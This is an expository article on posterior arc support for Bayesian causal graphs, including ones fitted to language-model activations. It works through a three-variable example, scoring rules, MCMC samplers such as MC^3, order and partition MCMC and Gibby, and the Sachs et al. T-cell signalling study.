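# Posterior arc support for causal graphs inferred from model activations

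## Causal graphs, activations and the support for an arc

Posterior arc support is the probability, given a data set and a prior, that the causal graph behind the data contains a particular arrow, or arc, from one variable to another. Statisticians calculate it by giving every candidate graph a weight and adding up the weights of the graphs that contain the arc. The idea comes from the study of Bayesian networks. It may be useful in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out. Some researchers in that field now fit causal graphs to numbers recorded inside language models and read the arcs as the mechanism, usually reporting only one graph. Arc support would give each arc in that graph a probability, but this probability is easy to misread, even with only three variables.

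### Activations, features and circuits

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer. Each number it computes on the way, for a given input, is an activation. Many researchers find single neurons hard to interpret and use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead: a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

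x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input (zero for most features), b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Their dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small language model, had 64 times as many entries as the list had numbers, and the unreconstructed part still held 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the model is a graph of components and connections and the circuit is a subgraph. The circuit counts as a good explanation if the behaviour survives disabling everything outside it. To find which components matter, researchers often use activation patching. In an example from Marks and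 colleagues, the input is "The teacher", and the measured quantity is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model again on the same words but set a single neuron to the value it takes on "The teachers". A large change in the measured quantity means that this neuron strongly influences the choice of verb.

Patching is an experiment, and running it on many thousands of features takes a lot of compute. Recording activations without intervening takes less. One runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, records the activations in a table with a row per input and a column per feature, and applies a causal discovery algorithm to the table. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, did this with 64 SAE features of GPT-2 Medium. They fitted a linear model with a penalty on cycles and kept one graph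 per data set.

A causal graph fitted to activations is a hypothesis about how those activations depend on one another across inputs. It relies on the same assumptions as a causal graph fitted to survey answers or blood samples. It is distinct from the network's wiring, which is fixed by the architecture and doesn't need to be inferred.

### What observation leaves open

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of variables and arcs, arranged so that nobody who follows the arcs forward ever returns to the starting point. The parents of a variable are those with an arc into it. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of the field, begins with the standard causal reading, in which each variable is a function of its parents and of a noise term of its own. If the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

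p(x₁, …, xₚ) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

For the chain X→Y→Z, the joint distribution is p(x)p(y|x)p(z|y). The chain has no arc between X and Z, which implies that X adds nothing to a prediction of Z once Y is known. This implication can be tested.

Reversing the first arc of the chain X→Y→Z gives the fork X←Y→Z, which factorises as p(y)p(x|y)p(z|y). Because p(y)p(x|y) equals p(x)p(y|x), this is the same product as the chain's, p(x)p(y|x)p(z|y). Reversing the second arc as well gives X←Y←Z, and the product is still the same. All three graphs imply a single conditional independence, that of X from Z given Y. DAGs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class.

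The graph X→Y←Z, a collider, is not in the class. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* explains that X and Z are independent in this graph but become associated after conditioning on Y. Ni credits Verma and Pearl with the general rule that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have arcs between the same pairs of variables and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arc between them.

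The choice of graph within a class matters a great deal to anyone who wants to act on the graph. Ni works with a linear system in which Y = bX + noise and Z = cY + noise (Ni writes W for Z).

Forcing X up by one unit changes Z by bc if the chain is true, and does not change Z if either of the other two graphs is true. With Gaussian noise, no amount of recorded data can distinguish the three graphs.

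Even the equivalence class depends on assumptions. One is causal sufficiency, which *Causal discovery and inference* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2016) defines as the absence of unmeasured common direct causes. A table of 64 features can easily violate this assumption. If two of the features respond to an unrecorded third, they will be correlated, and the algorithm may draw an arc between them that corresponds to nothing in the model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its regression method's assumptions of causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold only approximately in a language model. It adds that activations are deterministic, so the "noise" in its equations is the error of the linear approximation.

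Spirtes and Zhang also warn about associations that come from how variables are defined. For example, a country's yearly output correlates with its January output because the yearly total includes January. SAE features from the same layer are all functions of the same activations, so some of the correlations between them may also come from their definitions.

The other assumption is faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. (Interpretability researchers also use "faithful" in a different sense, for a circuit that preserves the model's behaviour.) *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives a classic example. Birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two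 effects cancelled exactly, pills and thrombosis would be statistically independent even though the pills affect thrombosis by both routes.

Spirtes and Zhang defend the assumption by arguing that exact cancellation has probability zero under any smooth prior on the coefficients. This argument is weaker for a finite sample, where a near-cancellation is hard to distinguish from an exact one. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the stricter condition needed for finite samples, which requires the correlation between any two connected variables to exceed some threshold λ.

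### The posterior over graphs

Write D for the table of data and G for a DAG. Bayes' rule gives

P(G|D) ∝ P(D|G) P(G)

P(G) is the prior probability of the graph. P(D|G) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the graph, averaged over the possible values of the graph's coefficients and noise variances. This averaging lowers the marginal likelihood of needlessly dense graphs, because the prior on an unnecessary coefficient is spread over many values that fit the data badly.

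In their software package *BCDAG*, Castelletti and Mascaro (2022) compute the marginal likelihood of Gaussian data with an exact formula, a product of one term per variable. They choose the priors on the coefficients so that all graphs in an equivalence class receive the same marginal likelihood. This seems right for linear Gaussian models, since equivalent graphs can produce exactly the same distributions and any preference among them would have to come from the prior.

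The support for an arc is then a sum:

support(X→Y) = Σ P(G|D) over all graphs G that contain X→Y

Adjacency support is the probability that an arc joins X and Y in either direction. It equals support(X→Y) plus support(Y→X), since no DAG contains both arcs. Arc support and adjacency support both differ from edge frequency, which is the share of repeated analyses in which an edge appears. *CIRCUS* (2026) calls its scores for circuit edges only "analogous" to posterior probabilities.

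One can write out all 25 DAGs for three variables. For six variables there are more than three million, according to *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience*. In *Causal Discovery on Higher-Order Interactions*, Zanga, Scutari and Stella (2025) put the limit of exhaustive search at 20 to 25 variables. Larger problems need a sampler such as MC^3, which visits graphs in proportion to their posterior probability.

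### Three variables and 25 graphs

This example uses 100 inputs and three activations, X, Y and Z, each standardised to mean zero and variance one. The correlations are 0.6 between X and Y, 0.6 between Y and Z, and 0.36 between X and Z. The correlation between X and Z equals 0.6 × 0.6, which is what a chain or a fork through Y would produce. Each of the 25 possible DAGs has prior probability 1/25.

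The calculation approximates the marginal likelihood with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common choice. The BIC divides the likelihood at the best-fitting coefficients by √n for each free parameter, where n is the number of observations. With n = 100, each additional arc means dividing by another factor of 10.

For Gaussian variables, the maximized likelihood depends only on the variance each variable has left after regression on its parents. It is proportional to the product of these residual variances raised to the power −n/2, which is −50 here.

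- In the chain X→Y→Z, X has no parents and keeps its variance of 1. Y and Z each keep 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The product is 0.4096, and the other two members of the class give the same three numbers in another order.
- In a graph with all three pairs joined, the product is again 0.4096. The third arc explains nothing, because the correlation of 0.36 already follows from the other two. The graph pays for the arc all the same and ends up with a tenth of the chain's weight.
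- In the collider X→Y←Z, X and Z both keep variance 1 and Y keeps about 0.47. The fit is worse by a factor of (0.4096/0.4706)⁵⁰, or about 0.001.

The remaining 15 graphs each omit at least one of the two strong connections and have weights below a millionth of the chain's. Dividing each graph's weight by the total, about 3.601, gives its posterior probability.

| Graphs | Number | Weight of each | Posterior of each | Posterior together |
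|---|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z, X←Y→Z | 3 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.833 |
| All three pairs joined | 6 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.167 |
| X→Y←Z | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| All others | 15 | under 0.000001 | about 0 | about 0 |

Adjacency support is 1.00 for X and Y, 1.00 for Y and Z, and 0.17 for X and Z. The data make it almost certain that arcs join the first two pairs. They are evidence against a direct connection between X and Z but don't rule it out.

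The 0.17 depends on the prior. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) points out that a uniform prior over DAGs puts almost all its mass on dense graphs, because most graphs are dense. It offers an alternative that divides a graph's prior by the number of variables once for each arc in the graph. With three variables, this lowers the adjacency support for X and Z to 0.06.

X→Y occurs in one of the three leading graphs and in three of the six fully joined ones, so its support is (1 + 0.3 + 0.001)/3.601 = 0.36. Y→X occurs in the other two leading graphs and the other three fully joined ones, so its support is 0.64. This figure is close to two thirds because the three leading graphs fit equally well and two of them contain Y→X. It is not evidence that Y drives X, though a reader who sees it in a results table will probably take it as mild evidence. With 10,000 observations and the same correlations,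 adjacency support for X and Z drops to 0.02, but support for the two directions moves only to 0.34 and 0.66. With still more data, the two directions stay near one third and two thirds.

Longer chains make this worse. Suppose the true graph is a directed chain of ten variables, and there is enough data to identify its equivalence class. The class has ten members, one for each variable from which all arcs can lead away, and only one of them contains the true first arc. Under a uniform prior, the true arc therefore gets a support of 0.1 and its reversal gets 0.9. Because high support can simply reflect how many members of the class contain an arc, one has to check whether the arc keeps its direction throughout the class before interpreting its support.

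Averaging effects across graphs has the same problem. In the three-variable example, raising X by one unit changes Z by 0.36 under some graphs and has no effect on Z under the rest. The posterior-weighted average is 0.12, which is not the effect under any of the 25 graphs.

Still, a method that returns a single graph does worse, because it hides the tie. Hill climbing, which Zanga and colleagues describe as a typical search, starts from an empty graph, adds, deletes or reverses one arc at a time, and stops when no change improves the score. Here it would stop at one of the three equivalent graphs. Which one depends on how the program breaks ties, possibly only on the order of the columns, and the output would not show that the other two graphs had the same score.

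The arithmetic also shows that a posterior can favor the wrong graph when faithfulness fails. In the thrombosis example, the true graph has three arcs. If the effects cancel perfectly, a two-arc collider in which pills and thrombosis both point to pregnancy fits the data just as well. At 100 observations, BIC gives this wrong graph ten times the weight of the true one, and this ratio grows with the sample size.

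Something other than conditional independence has to determine direction. Ni reviews several candidates, including non-Gaussian noise, which can identify every arc of a linear chain, and noise with equal variance in every variable. Equal variance depends on the units of measurement, so standardising the columns, as in the example, can remove the information about direction. Prior knowledge also helps. Castelletti (2023), in *Learning Bayesian networks*, restricts the search to DAGs that respect arc directions known beforehand. The order of a network's layers could provide these directions.

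### Reducing the posterior to one graph

There are two common ways to extract a single graph from a posterior. One is to take the maximum a posteriori (MAP) graph, which is the graph with the highest posterior probability. In the example, three graphs tie for the highest probability at 0.28 each, so even an ideal MAP graph is more likely to be wrong than right. With dozens of variables, the MAP graph may have only a tiny fraction of the probability.

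The median probability graph contains every arc whose support exceeds 0.5. Castelletti takes the idea from Barbieri and Berger, who proposed it for choosing variables in a regression. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) notes that the median model was optimal for prediction in that setting. For the three variables, the rule picks Y→X and Y→Z, both with support 0.64, and so returns the fork. There is no more reason to choose the fork than either chain, but the rule selects it because each of its arcs also appears in one of the chains.

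The rule can also miss a connection altogether. With only two variables, each direction gets a support of at most 0.5, however strongly the variables are correlated. Neither direction passes the threshold, so the median graph is empty even when the adjacency support is close to 1. *Approximate Bayesian inference of directed acyclic graphs in biology with flexible priors* (2019) avoids this by applying the cutoff of 0.5 to the presence of an edge in either direction. It warns that under one of its priors, even a support of 0.2 for each direction can be strong evidence that an edge exists.

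Small samples have a similar effect. Castelletti simulated networks of 20 binary variables, and with 100 observations the median graph recovered none of the true arcs. With 2,000 it recovered about two thirds, when the search was given no arc directions in advance. A region without arcs in a median graph may therefore mean only that the sample was small.

The median graph also doesn't have to be a DAG. Suppose the posterior divides equally among the graphs A→B→C, B→C→A and C→A→B. Each of the arcs A→B, B→C and C→A appears in two of the three graphs, so each has a support of 0.67. All three pass the threshold and form a loop. A stricter threshold rules out only shorter loops. Every DAG lacks at least one arc of any given loop, so the supports around a loop of k arcs average at most (k − 1)/k. Requiring support above 0.9 therefore rules out loops of up to ten arcs, but not longer ones.

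This happens because arcs are not independent of one another, and a table of separate supports doesn't show how often they occur together. In the three-variable example, X→Y and Z→Y each have a support of 0.36. If they were independent, the probability that both are present would be 0.13, but the graphs that contain both have a total probability of only 0.06. Zanga and colleagues describe the usual method for avoiding loops, which they apply to graphs from resampled data. The method adds arcs one at a time in descending order of support and skips any arc that would close a loop. The result is always a DAG, but its posterior probability may be very low.

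## How MC^3 samples causal graphs

Listing every graph, as in the three-variable example, quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Eaton and Murphy (2012), in *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC*, count 29,281 DAGs for five variables and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for nine. For ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need about 130 years to score them all.

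MC^3 (Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition) visits only a sample of the graphs. It moves from one DAG to the next by proposing single-arc changes, some of which it rejects. The rejection rule ensures that, in the long run, it spends time at each graph in proportion to the graph's posterior probability. Madigan and York introduced the method in 1995. According to Kuipers and Moffa's *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs* (2015), the original version only added and deleted arcs, and reversal came in 2003. Eaton and Murphy use the name for the version that adds, deletes and reverses arcs, and the steps below follow them.

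### The steps of the walk

The neighbours of a graph G are the DAGs that differ from it by one added, deleted or reversed arc. N(G) is the number of neighbours.

1. Start from any DAG, often the one without arcs.
2. List the neighbours of the current graph G, leaving out every change that would close a loop. Pick one of them, G′, at random.
3. Calculate r = [P(D|G′) P(G′)] / [P(D|G) P(G)] × N(G) / N(G′).
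4. If r is at least 1, move to G′. Otherwise move with probability r. If the move fails, record G once more.
5. Repeat many times, then throw away the early records (the burn-in), which still depend on the starting graph.
6. Estimate the support for each arc as the share of the remaining records that contain it.

The quantity r is the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. It compares only two graphs, so the sum over all graphs cancels and does not have to be calculated.

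### Two moves on the three-variable example

In the example with 100 inputs, the chain X→Y→Z has weight 1 and five neighbours. The sampler can reach them by deleting either arc, reversing either arc, or adding X→Z. It cannot add Z→X, because that would create a cycle.

Suppose the sampler proposes adding X→Z. The new graph has weight 0.1. It also has five neighbours: three deletions and two reversals, since reversing X→Z would create a loop. So r = 0.1 × 5/5 = 0.1, and the sampler accepts this proposal one time in ten.

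Now suppose the sampler proposes reversing X→Y, which would produce the fork X←Y→Z. The fork has the same weight as the chain, but it has six neighbours to the chain's five because an arc added between X and Z could now point either way. So r = 1 × 5/6, and the sampler rejects the move with probability 1/6 even though the two graphs have equal weight.

This rejection corrects an imbalance in the proposals. The sampler proposes the fork from the chain one time in five, but proposes the chain from the fork only one time in six. Without the factor 5/6, it would visit the fork 6/5 times as often as the chain, and the support for X→Y would be 0.34 instead of 0.36. With the factor, it moves between the two graphs equally often in both directions (1/5 × 5/6 = 1/6).

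The sampler almost always rejects the other three proposals. Reversing Y→Z gives the collider, which the sampler accepts less than once in a thousand tries. It accepts the deletion of either arc about twice in a billion tries. The sampler leaves the chain in only 19 percent of steps, even in this small problem.

Reversal also matters because a sampler that could only add and delete arcs would have to remove X→Y before it could add Y→X, and with these numbers it would practically never accept the removal. A run of a million steps would then typically give a support near 0 or near 1 for X→Y, depending on which direction it added first, although the correct value is 0.36. Kuipers and Moffa saw something similar with five simulated variables and 100 observations. Without reversal, their runs of 50,000 steps did not approach the best-scoring graph.

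### Scores that split into one term per variable

A long walk is practical only if each step takes little computation, which is possible here because the marginal likelihood is a product with one term for each variable and its parents. The likelihood already has this form, since the joint distribution of a DAG has one factor per variable. Averaging over the parameters preserves this form if the priors on different variables' parameters are independent, each prior depends only on that variable's own parents, and no data are missing. The average of the product is then the product of the averages.

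Adding X→Z therefore changes only the term for Z, while reversing X→Y changes the terms for X and Y. Even in a network of 441 variables, the sampler recalculates only one or two terms per step, or looks them up if it has already calculated them.

### BDeu for discrete data

For variables with a few possible values, such as a feature recorded as on or off, the usual score is BDeu (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform). The term for one variable is

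∏ⱼ [ Γ(aⱼ) / Γ(aⱼ + nⱼ) × ∏ₖ Γ(aⱼₖ + nⱼₖ) / Γ(aⱼₖ) ]

Here j runs over the combinations of the parents' values, k runs over the variable's own values, and nⱼₖ is the number of observations with that combination. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution with aⱼₖ = α/(rq), where r is the number of values of the variable and q is the number of parent combinations. aⱼ and nⱼ are the sums of aⱼₖ and nⱼₖ over k. The user chooses only α, the equivalent sample size, which acts like α imaginary observations spread evenly over all the cells.

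*Dirichlet Bayesian Network Scores and the Maximum Relative Entropy Principle* (Scutari, 2017) shows that this can shift the support for an arc by a large amount. In one example, a binary variable X has two binary parents, Z and W, and there are three observations for each of the four parent combinations. The question is whether a third variable, Y, is also a parent of X. Z and W determine Y in these data, so only four of the eight possible combinations of Y, Z and W occur, with the same counts as before. Adding Y therefore can't improve any prediction of the observed data.

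If the graphs with and without Y→X are the only candidates and have equal prior probability, one would expect the support for Y→X to be at most 0.5. When X takes a single value within each combination of parent values, BDeu gives 0.57 with α = 1 and 0.71 with α = 10. In a second version of the data, X splits two to one within each combination, and the same α values give 0.09 and 0.27. Scutari attributes the problem to the four combinations that never occur. They take up half of the imaginary sample, so the score compares the two graphs under priors of different strength.

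Sparse activations would produce many such gaps. If two features each fire independently on 2 percent of inputs, there is about a two-in-three chance that they never fire together in 1,000 inputs. Ordinary data sets have the problem too. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) describes a study in which all 15 real data sets had too few observations for BDeu's results to be stable over a reasonable range of α. The study concluded that "almost every real-world dataset might be too sparse for BDeu".

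Raising α does not solve the problem. Scutari cites simulations in which values between 1 and 20 led to best graphs with markedly different numbers of arcs, and larger values tended to add arcs. In an example in *A Bayesian Network Scoring Metric* (2013), BDeu consistently gave a higher score to the graph with an arc than to the one without when α exceeded 250 and there were more than 500 observations. Scutari recommends a variant called BDs, which spreads the imaginary sample only over the parent combinations that occur in the data and so scores the two graphs in the example equally. But *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* points out that when some combinations are missing, BDs no longer gives equivalent graphs the same score, so switching to it may replace a bias about whether an arc exists with a bias about its direction.

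### BGe for linear Gaussian data

BGe (Bayesian Gaussian equivalent) plays the same role for continuous variables with linear dependence and Gaussian noise. It uses an inverse Wishart prior on the covariance matrix, and the prior's degrees of freedom again act like an imaginary sample size. Kuipers and Moffa note that the published formula contained an error until recently, and that earlier comparisons of samplers most likely used a wrong version.

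Arc support also depends on the prior over parameters. In the three-variable example, BIC gave an adjacency support of 0.17 for X and Z. With the same data and prior over graphs, BGe gives about 0.08 with 5 degrees of freedom, a common default for three variables. It gives about 0.32 with 15 degrees of freedom and the scale of the prior adjusted in the usual way. A stronger prior puts more weight on coefficients near zero, so an unnecessary arc with a coefficient near zero is penalized less.

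BDeu and BGe both give equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood, but not every Bayesian score does. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (Nazari, Arashi and Sadeghkhani, 2026) proposes a score with a different prior on the coefficients and tests it on the three equivalent versions of a three-variable chain. Their log scores differ by up to 29 on a single data set, a factor of about four trillion. A sampler using this score would put practically all the posterior on one of three graphs that Gaussian data cannot distinguish, and the arc supports would be near 0 and 1. In all 174 equivalence classes drawn from random four-variable graphs, one member also scored higher than the rest.

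Nazari and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and argue that their score finds more of the true edges. With 20 variables and 100 observations, it reaches an F1 of 0.54 (a combined measure of missed and false edges, where 1 is best), against 0.23 for BGe. They also report that the recovered edges have the right directions, even with BGe. This is hard to reconcile with BGe's design, which gives equivalent graphs the same score, so their results on direction deserve some suspicion.

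For linear models with non-Gaussian noise, where the data can also reveal direction, Ni mentions a software package, cyclinbayes, that runs the single-arc walk.

### Priors over the graphs

The prior P(G) enters r separately from the score. The sparse prior divides a graph's prior weight by the number of variables n for each arc, which corresponds to an average of roughly one parent per variable. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* adds that dividing by n/μ instead gives an average of roughly μ parents, so a researcher with a rough idea of the graph's density can set μ to match.

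Most programs also limit the number of parents per variable to save time, and this limit is part of the prior too. In the three-variable example, a limit of one parent would exclude all six fully joined graphs and push the adjacency support of X and Z from 0.17 to practically zero. A reader of the results table would mistake the software's restriction for strong evidence against a direct connection.

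Priors can also affect edge direction. Nazari and colleagues give every DAG with the same undirected edges the same prior probability, so an equivalence class with more DAGs gets more total prior probability. One could sample equivalence classes instead of DAGs, but Kuipers and Moffa report that such walks converge notably more slowly. They add that a class contains only about four DAGs on average, so correcting a sample of DAGs afterwards should be the better option.

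### Why the walk is slow

MC^3 changes one arc at a time, so moving between two graphs with high posterior probability that differ in many arcs may require passing through graphs with low posterior probability. Eaton and Murphy find that MC^3 does not mix well beyond about ten variables, meaning that it takes too long to move between regions of high posterior probability.

Kuipers and Moffa show this on the Boston Housing data, which have 14 variables and 506 observations. They ran the single-arc walk for a million steps from several random seeds. The runs settled at different scores, some far below that of the best graph, and stayed there. Each run looked stable on its own, so a researcher with only one could easily have taken it for a good sample and reported arc supports that would have conflicted with those from another seed.

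### Larger moves and exact sums

In 2003, Friedman and Koller proposed order MCMC, which moves through orderings of the variables instead of graphs. Each variable's parents must lie on one side of it in the ordering, so loops cannot arise and each variable's parents can vary independently of the others'. The total weight of the DAGs that fit an ordering is then a product of sums, one sum per variable over its permitted parent sets. For 14 variables, one ordering covers 2⁹¹ DAGs. On the Boston data, all the order MCMC runs that Kuipers and Moffa show reached the best graph within 150,000 steps.

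Sampling orderings introduces a bias, because the method counts a DAG once for each ordering it fits. The chain X→Y→Z fits only one ordering, but the fork X←Y→Z fits two, because X and Z may come in either order after Y. In the three-variable example, this double counting lowers the support for X→Y from 0.36 to 0.28 and raises the support for Y→X from 0.64 to 0.72. More data do not help, because, as Eaton and Murphy stress, data can never outweigh a prior preference within an equivalence class. With ten variables, a DAG fits about 30 orderings on average, and counting the orderings for a given DAG is computationally very hard.

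How much this matters depends on the purpose. In *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks*, the paper on the BiDAG software package, Suter, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) cite simulations in which averaged graphs from order MCMC came very close to the true ones. That result is more reassuring for someone who wants a good graph than for someone who wants to report 0.28 or 0.36 as a probability.

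Partition MCMC, Kuipers and Moffa's method, removes the double counting by sorting the variables into layers. The first layer contains all variables without parents, and each later layer contains the remaining variables whose parents are all in earlier layers. The fork X ← Y → Z has Y in the first layer and X and Z in the second. Every DAG has exactly one such arrangement, so the sample is unbiased, but the method is slower than order MCMC. On the Boston data, most runs of 60,000 steps came close to the best graph.

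Another remedy keeps the walk on graphs but allows larger steps. In the edge-reversal move of Grzegorczyk and Husmeier, the sampler reverses an arc and draws new parents for both of its ends, choosing high-scoring parent sets more often. This move can't reach every graph by itself, so the sampler has to alternate it with ordinary moves. Kuipers and Moffa tried it with the single-arc walk and with partition MCMC. In their simulation of a densely connected 14-variable network, partition MCMC with edge reversal found the best graphs most reliably.

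Small problems don't need a walk, because dynamic programming computes exact arc supports by reusing partial sums over parent sets, without listing the graphs. Eaton and Murphy's program took one second for ten variables and six minutes for twenty on a standard laptop of the time. Memory and time grow exponentially, so the practical limit is about twenty variables. This fast version has the same bias towards graphs that fit many orderings. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* uses a slower algorithm that avoids the bias, whose running time grows as n3ⁿ instead of n2ⁿ.

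Dynamic programming also can't give path probabilities, such as the probability that X influences Z through any chain of arcs. Eaton and Murphy solve this by using the exact arc supports to propose whole new graphs within the walk. The accept-or-refuse step then corrects for the biased prior, and the sampled graphs can be used to estimate path probabilities.

### Checking convergence

Comparing runs often shows that a walk has not run long enough, although nobody can prove that it has. Suter and colleagues recommend starting several runs from different random points, discarding the burn-in (the first 20 percent by default), and calculating the support for every arc in each run. One then plots the supports from one run against those from another. If both runs have converged, the points lie close to the diagonal.

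Suter and colleagues demonstrate the check on simulated data with 100 variables and 100 observations. For two runs of order MCMC, the points lie close to the diagonal. For two runs of partition MCMC, several arcs have high support in one run and low support in the other, and BiDAG marks those that differ by more than 0.3. Partition MCMC would be unbiased in the long run, but it did not converge in this example. Suter and colleagues continue with the order MCMC sample, which converged but has a built-in bias.

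Small differences between runs are normal. BiDAG saves about 1,000 graphs by default. If these were independent draws, the estimated support for an arc with a true support of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.016. Successive graphs in a walk resemble each other, so the actual error is larger. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs may have missed the same region.

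### Gibby and networks with hundreds of variables

Long runs now take much less time. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* presents a program called Gibby and compares its speed with the standard single-arc sampler's on five benchmark networks. For each network, the researchers generated 1,000 observations and ran both programs for 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, timing the second half. They used the sparse prior and limited each node to the largest number of parents that any node has in the true network.

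| Network | Variables | Arcs | Accepted steps | Standard sampler, million steps per second | Gibby, million steps per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | 37 | 46 | 0.50% | 3.0 | 67 | 22 |
| HAILFINDER | 56 | 66 | 0.31% | 3.1 | 91 | 29 |
| PATHFINDER | 109 | 195 | 0.34% | 1.9 | 19 | 10 |
| ANDES | 223 | 338 | 0.058% | 2.0 | 58 | 29 |
| PIGS | 441 | 592 | 0.017% | 3.1 | 582 | 188 |

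Short runs on large networks are of little use because so few proposed changes are accepted. On PIGS, a network with 592 arcs, the acceptance rate is 0.017 percent, so a million steps produce about 170 accepted changes. Earlier studies typically ran a few million steps.

Gibby saves time by skipping over rejected changes. It keeps a table of the probability of accepting each possible change, ignoring loops at first. The sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the chance of proposing that change, determines how long the walk is likely to stay at the current graph. Gibby draws this waiting time at random and jumps ahead. It then picks a change with probability proportional to its table entry and rejects it only if it would close a loop. On PIGS, a jump covers about 700 steps on average. At the measured speeds, 2 × 10¹⁰ steps on PIGS take about 1.8 hours with the standard sampler and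 about 34 seconds with Gibby. With 500 observations instead of 1,000, the speed-up on PIGS was about 485-fold.

Both programs simulate the same walk, so Gibby needs as many single-arc steps as the other program to move between regions. For the accuracy tests, the researchers therefore added edge-reversal moves and a related move that redraws the parents of a variable and of its children. They also found a way to discard parent sets that contribute almost nothing to the sums these larger moves require.

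Four data sets, with 8 to 20 variables, were small enough to check the estimates against exact or near-exact arc supports. Gibby's largest error over all arcs quickly became small and kept shrinking as the sample grew. BiDAG's partition MCMC improved with time on the 8-variable network, but its errors stayed high on the other three. Kuipers and Moffa, who invented partition MCMC, co-wrote the Gibby study, so the test was probably fair to the older method.

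No exact values exist for the larger networks. On HAILFINDER and ANDES, five runs of Gibby gave very similar arc supports, while BiDAG's runs often got stuck in different places. All of Gibby's runs started from the empty graph, so their agreement is somewhat less convincing than if they had started from different graphs. The study also used only one data set of each size per network.

These tests measure how fast and how reliably a sampler approximates the posterior, and the researchers state that they were not trying to find out whether the arcs are true. Even a perfect sampler would give high support to a wrong arc if most of the high-scoring graphs contained it. This can happen even when the data come from a DAG and the score has the right form, as in these tests. On the large networks, both samplers soon reached graphs with a higher posterior probability than the graph that had generated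 the data.

These tests used only discrete data, while raw activations are continuous. Gibby can also use BGe, a score for continuous variables, but the study did not test it.

### Variational and flow-based samplers

Some newer methods train a model to produce graphs directly. DiBS gives each variable a list of numbers and calculates the probability of an arc from the lists of the two variables it connects, so gradient descent can adjust all the probabilities at once. DAG-GFlowNet builds a graph one arc at a time. It is trained to produce finished graphs in proportion to their posterior probability, with an objective that accounts for different sequences of additions ending in the same graph. Once trained, it can draw independent graphs without burn-in.

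The Gibby study tested DAG-GFlowNet directly. After about 30 minutes of training, only its best runs estimated the arc supports well for the 8-variable network, and even the best runs did poorly with 11 variables. With 17 or more variables, the program froze and had made no progress after 12 hours. The researchers used the default settings, so tuning might improve these results.

BCD Nets and BayesDAG use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the closest match to the posterior. Both assume continuous data, so they would suit activations better than a method for discrete data. The researchers left them out of the comparison because of this assumption and called for a separate study.

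## Protein signalling in T cells, an averaged graph tested by experiment

Biologists were averaging causal graphs long before interpretability researchers fitted any to activations. In the best-known case, *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data* (Sachs et al., 2005) inferred a network among 11 signalling molecules in human T cells, a type of white blood cell, and then tested one of its arcs in the laboratory.

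### Eleven molecules in 5,400 cells

Signalling molecules carry messages inside a cell, often by attaching phosphate groups to one another. A flow cytometer can measure several of them at once in a single cell, so each cell gives one row of 11 numbers. Sachs et al. used nine conditions. In two, the cells received only general stimulation, and in the other seven they received a chemical with a more specific action, such as U0126, which inhibits the protein Mek. The data set contained 5,400 cells, 600 from each condition.

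The researchers replaced each measurement with one of three levels: low, medium or high. They did this because most concentrations cluster near zero, with a long tail of high values, and some of the dependences are not linear. *Reproducing the causal signalling network in Sachs et al., Science (2005)*, a tutorial for the software package bnlearn, shows both problems when it repeats the analysis. A linear Gaussian analysis of the cells without specific interventions found only eight connections. Three levels can accommodate skewed and non-linear data, but the analysis then ignores the order of the levels.

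Sachs et al. searched for high-scoring graphs rather than running MC^3. They changed one arc at a time, restarted the search many times, and averaged 500 of the resulting graphs. They reported an arc if it appeared in at least 85 percent of these graphs, so the threshold applies to the arc's frequency among them, not to its posterior probability.

Seventeen arcs passed the threshold. Fifteen matched connections well established in the literature, though one, between the molecules Plcγ and PIP3, pointed the wrong way. Earlier reports gave some support to the other two, PKC→PKA in rat heart cells and Erk→Akt in colon cancer cells. The graph missed three established connections. Sachs et al. suspected feedback loops, which a DAG cannot represent.

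Some arcs stand for indirect effects. PKC influences Mek through the protein Raf, which is one of the 11 variables, but the graph has a direct arc PKC→Mek as well as the path PKC→Raf→Mek. Sachs et al. explain that Raf can carry phosphate groups at several sites and that their antibody detected only one of them. PKC's influence through the other sites was not measured, so it appeared as a direct arc to Mek.

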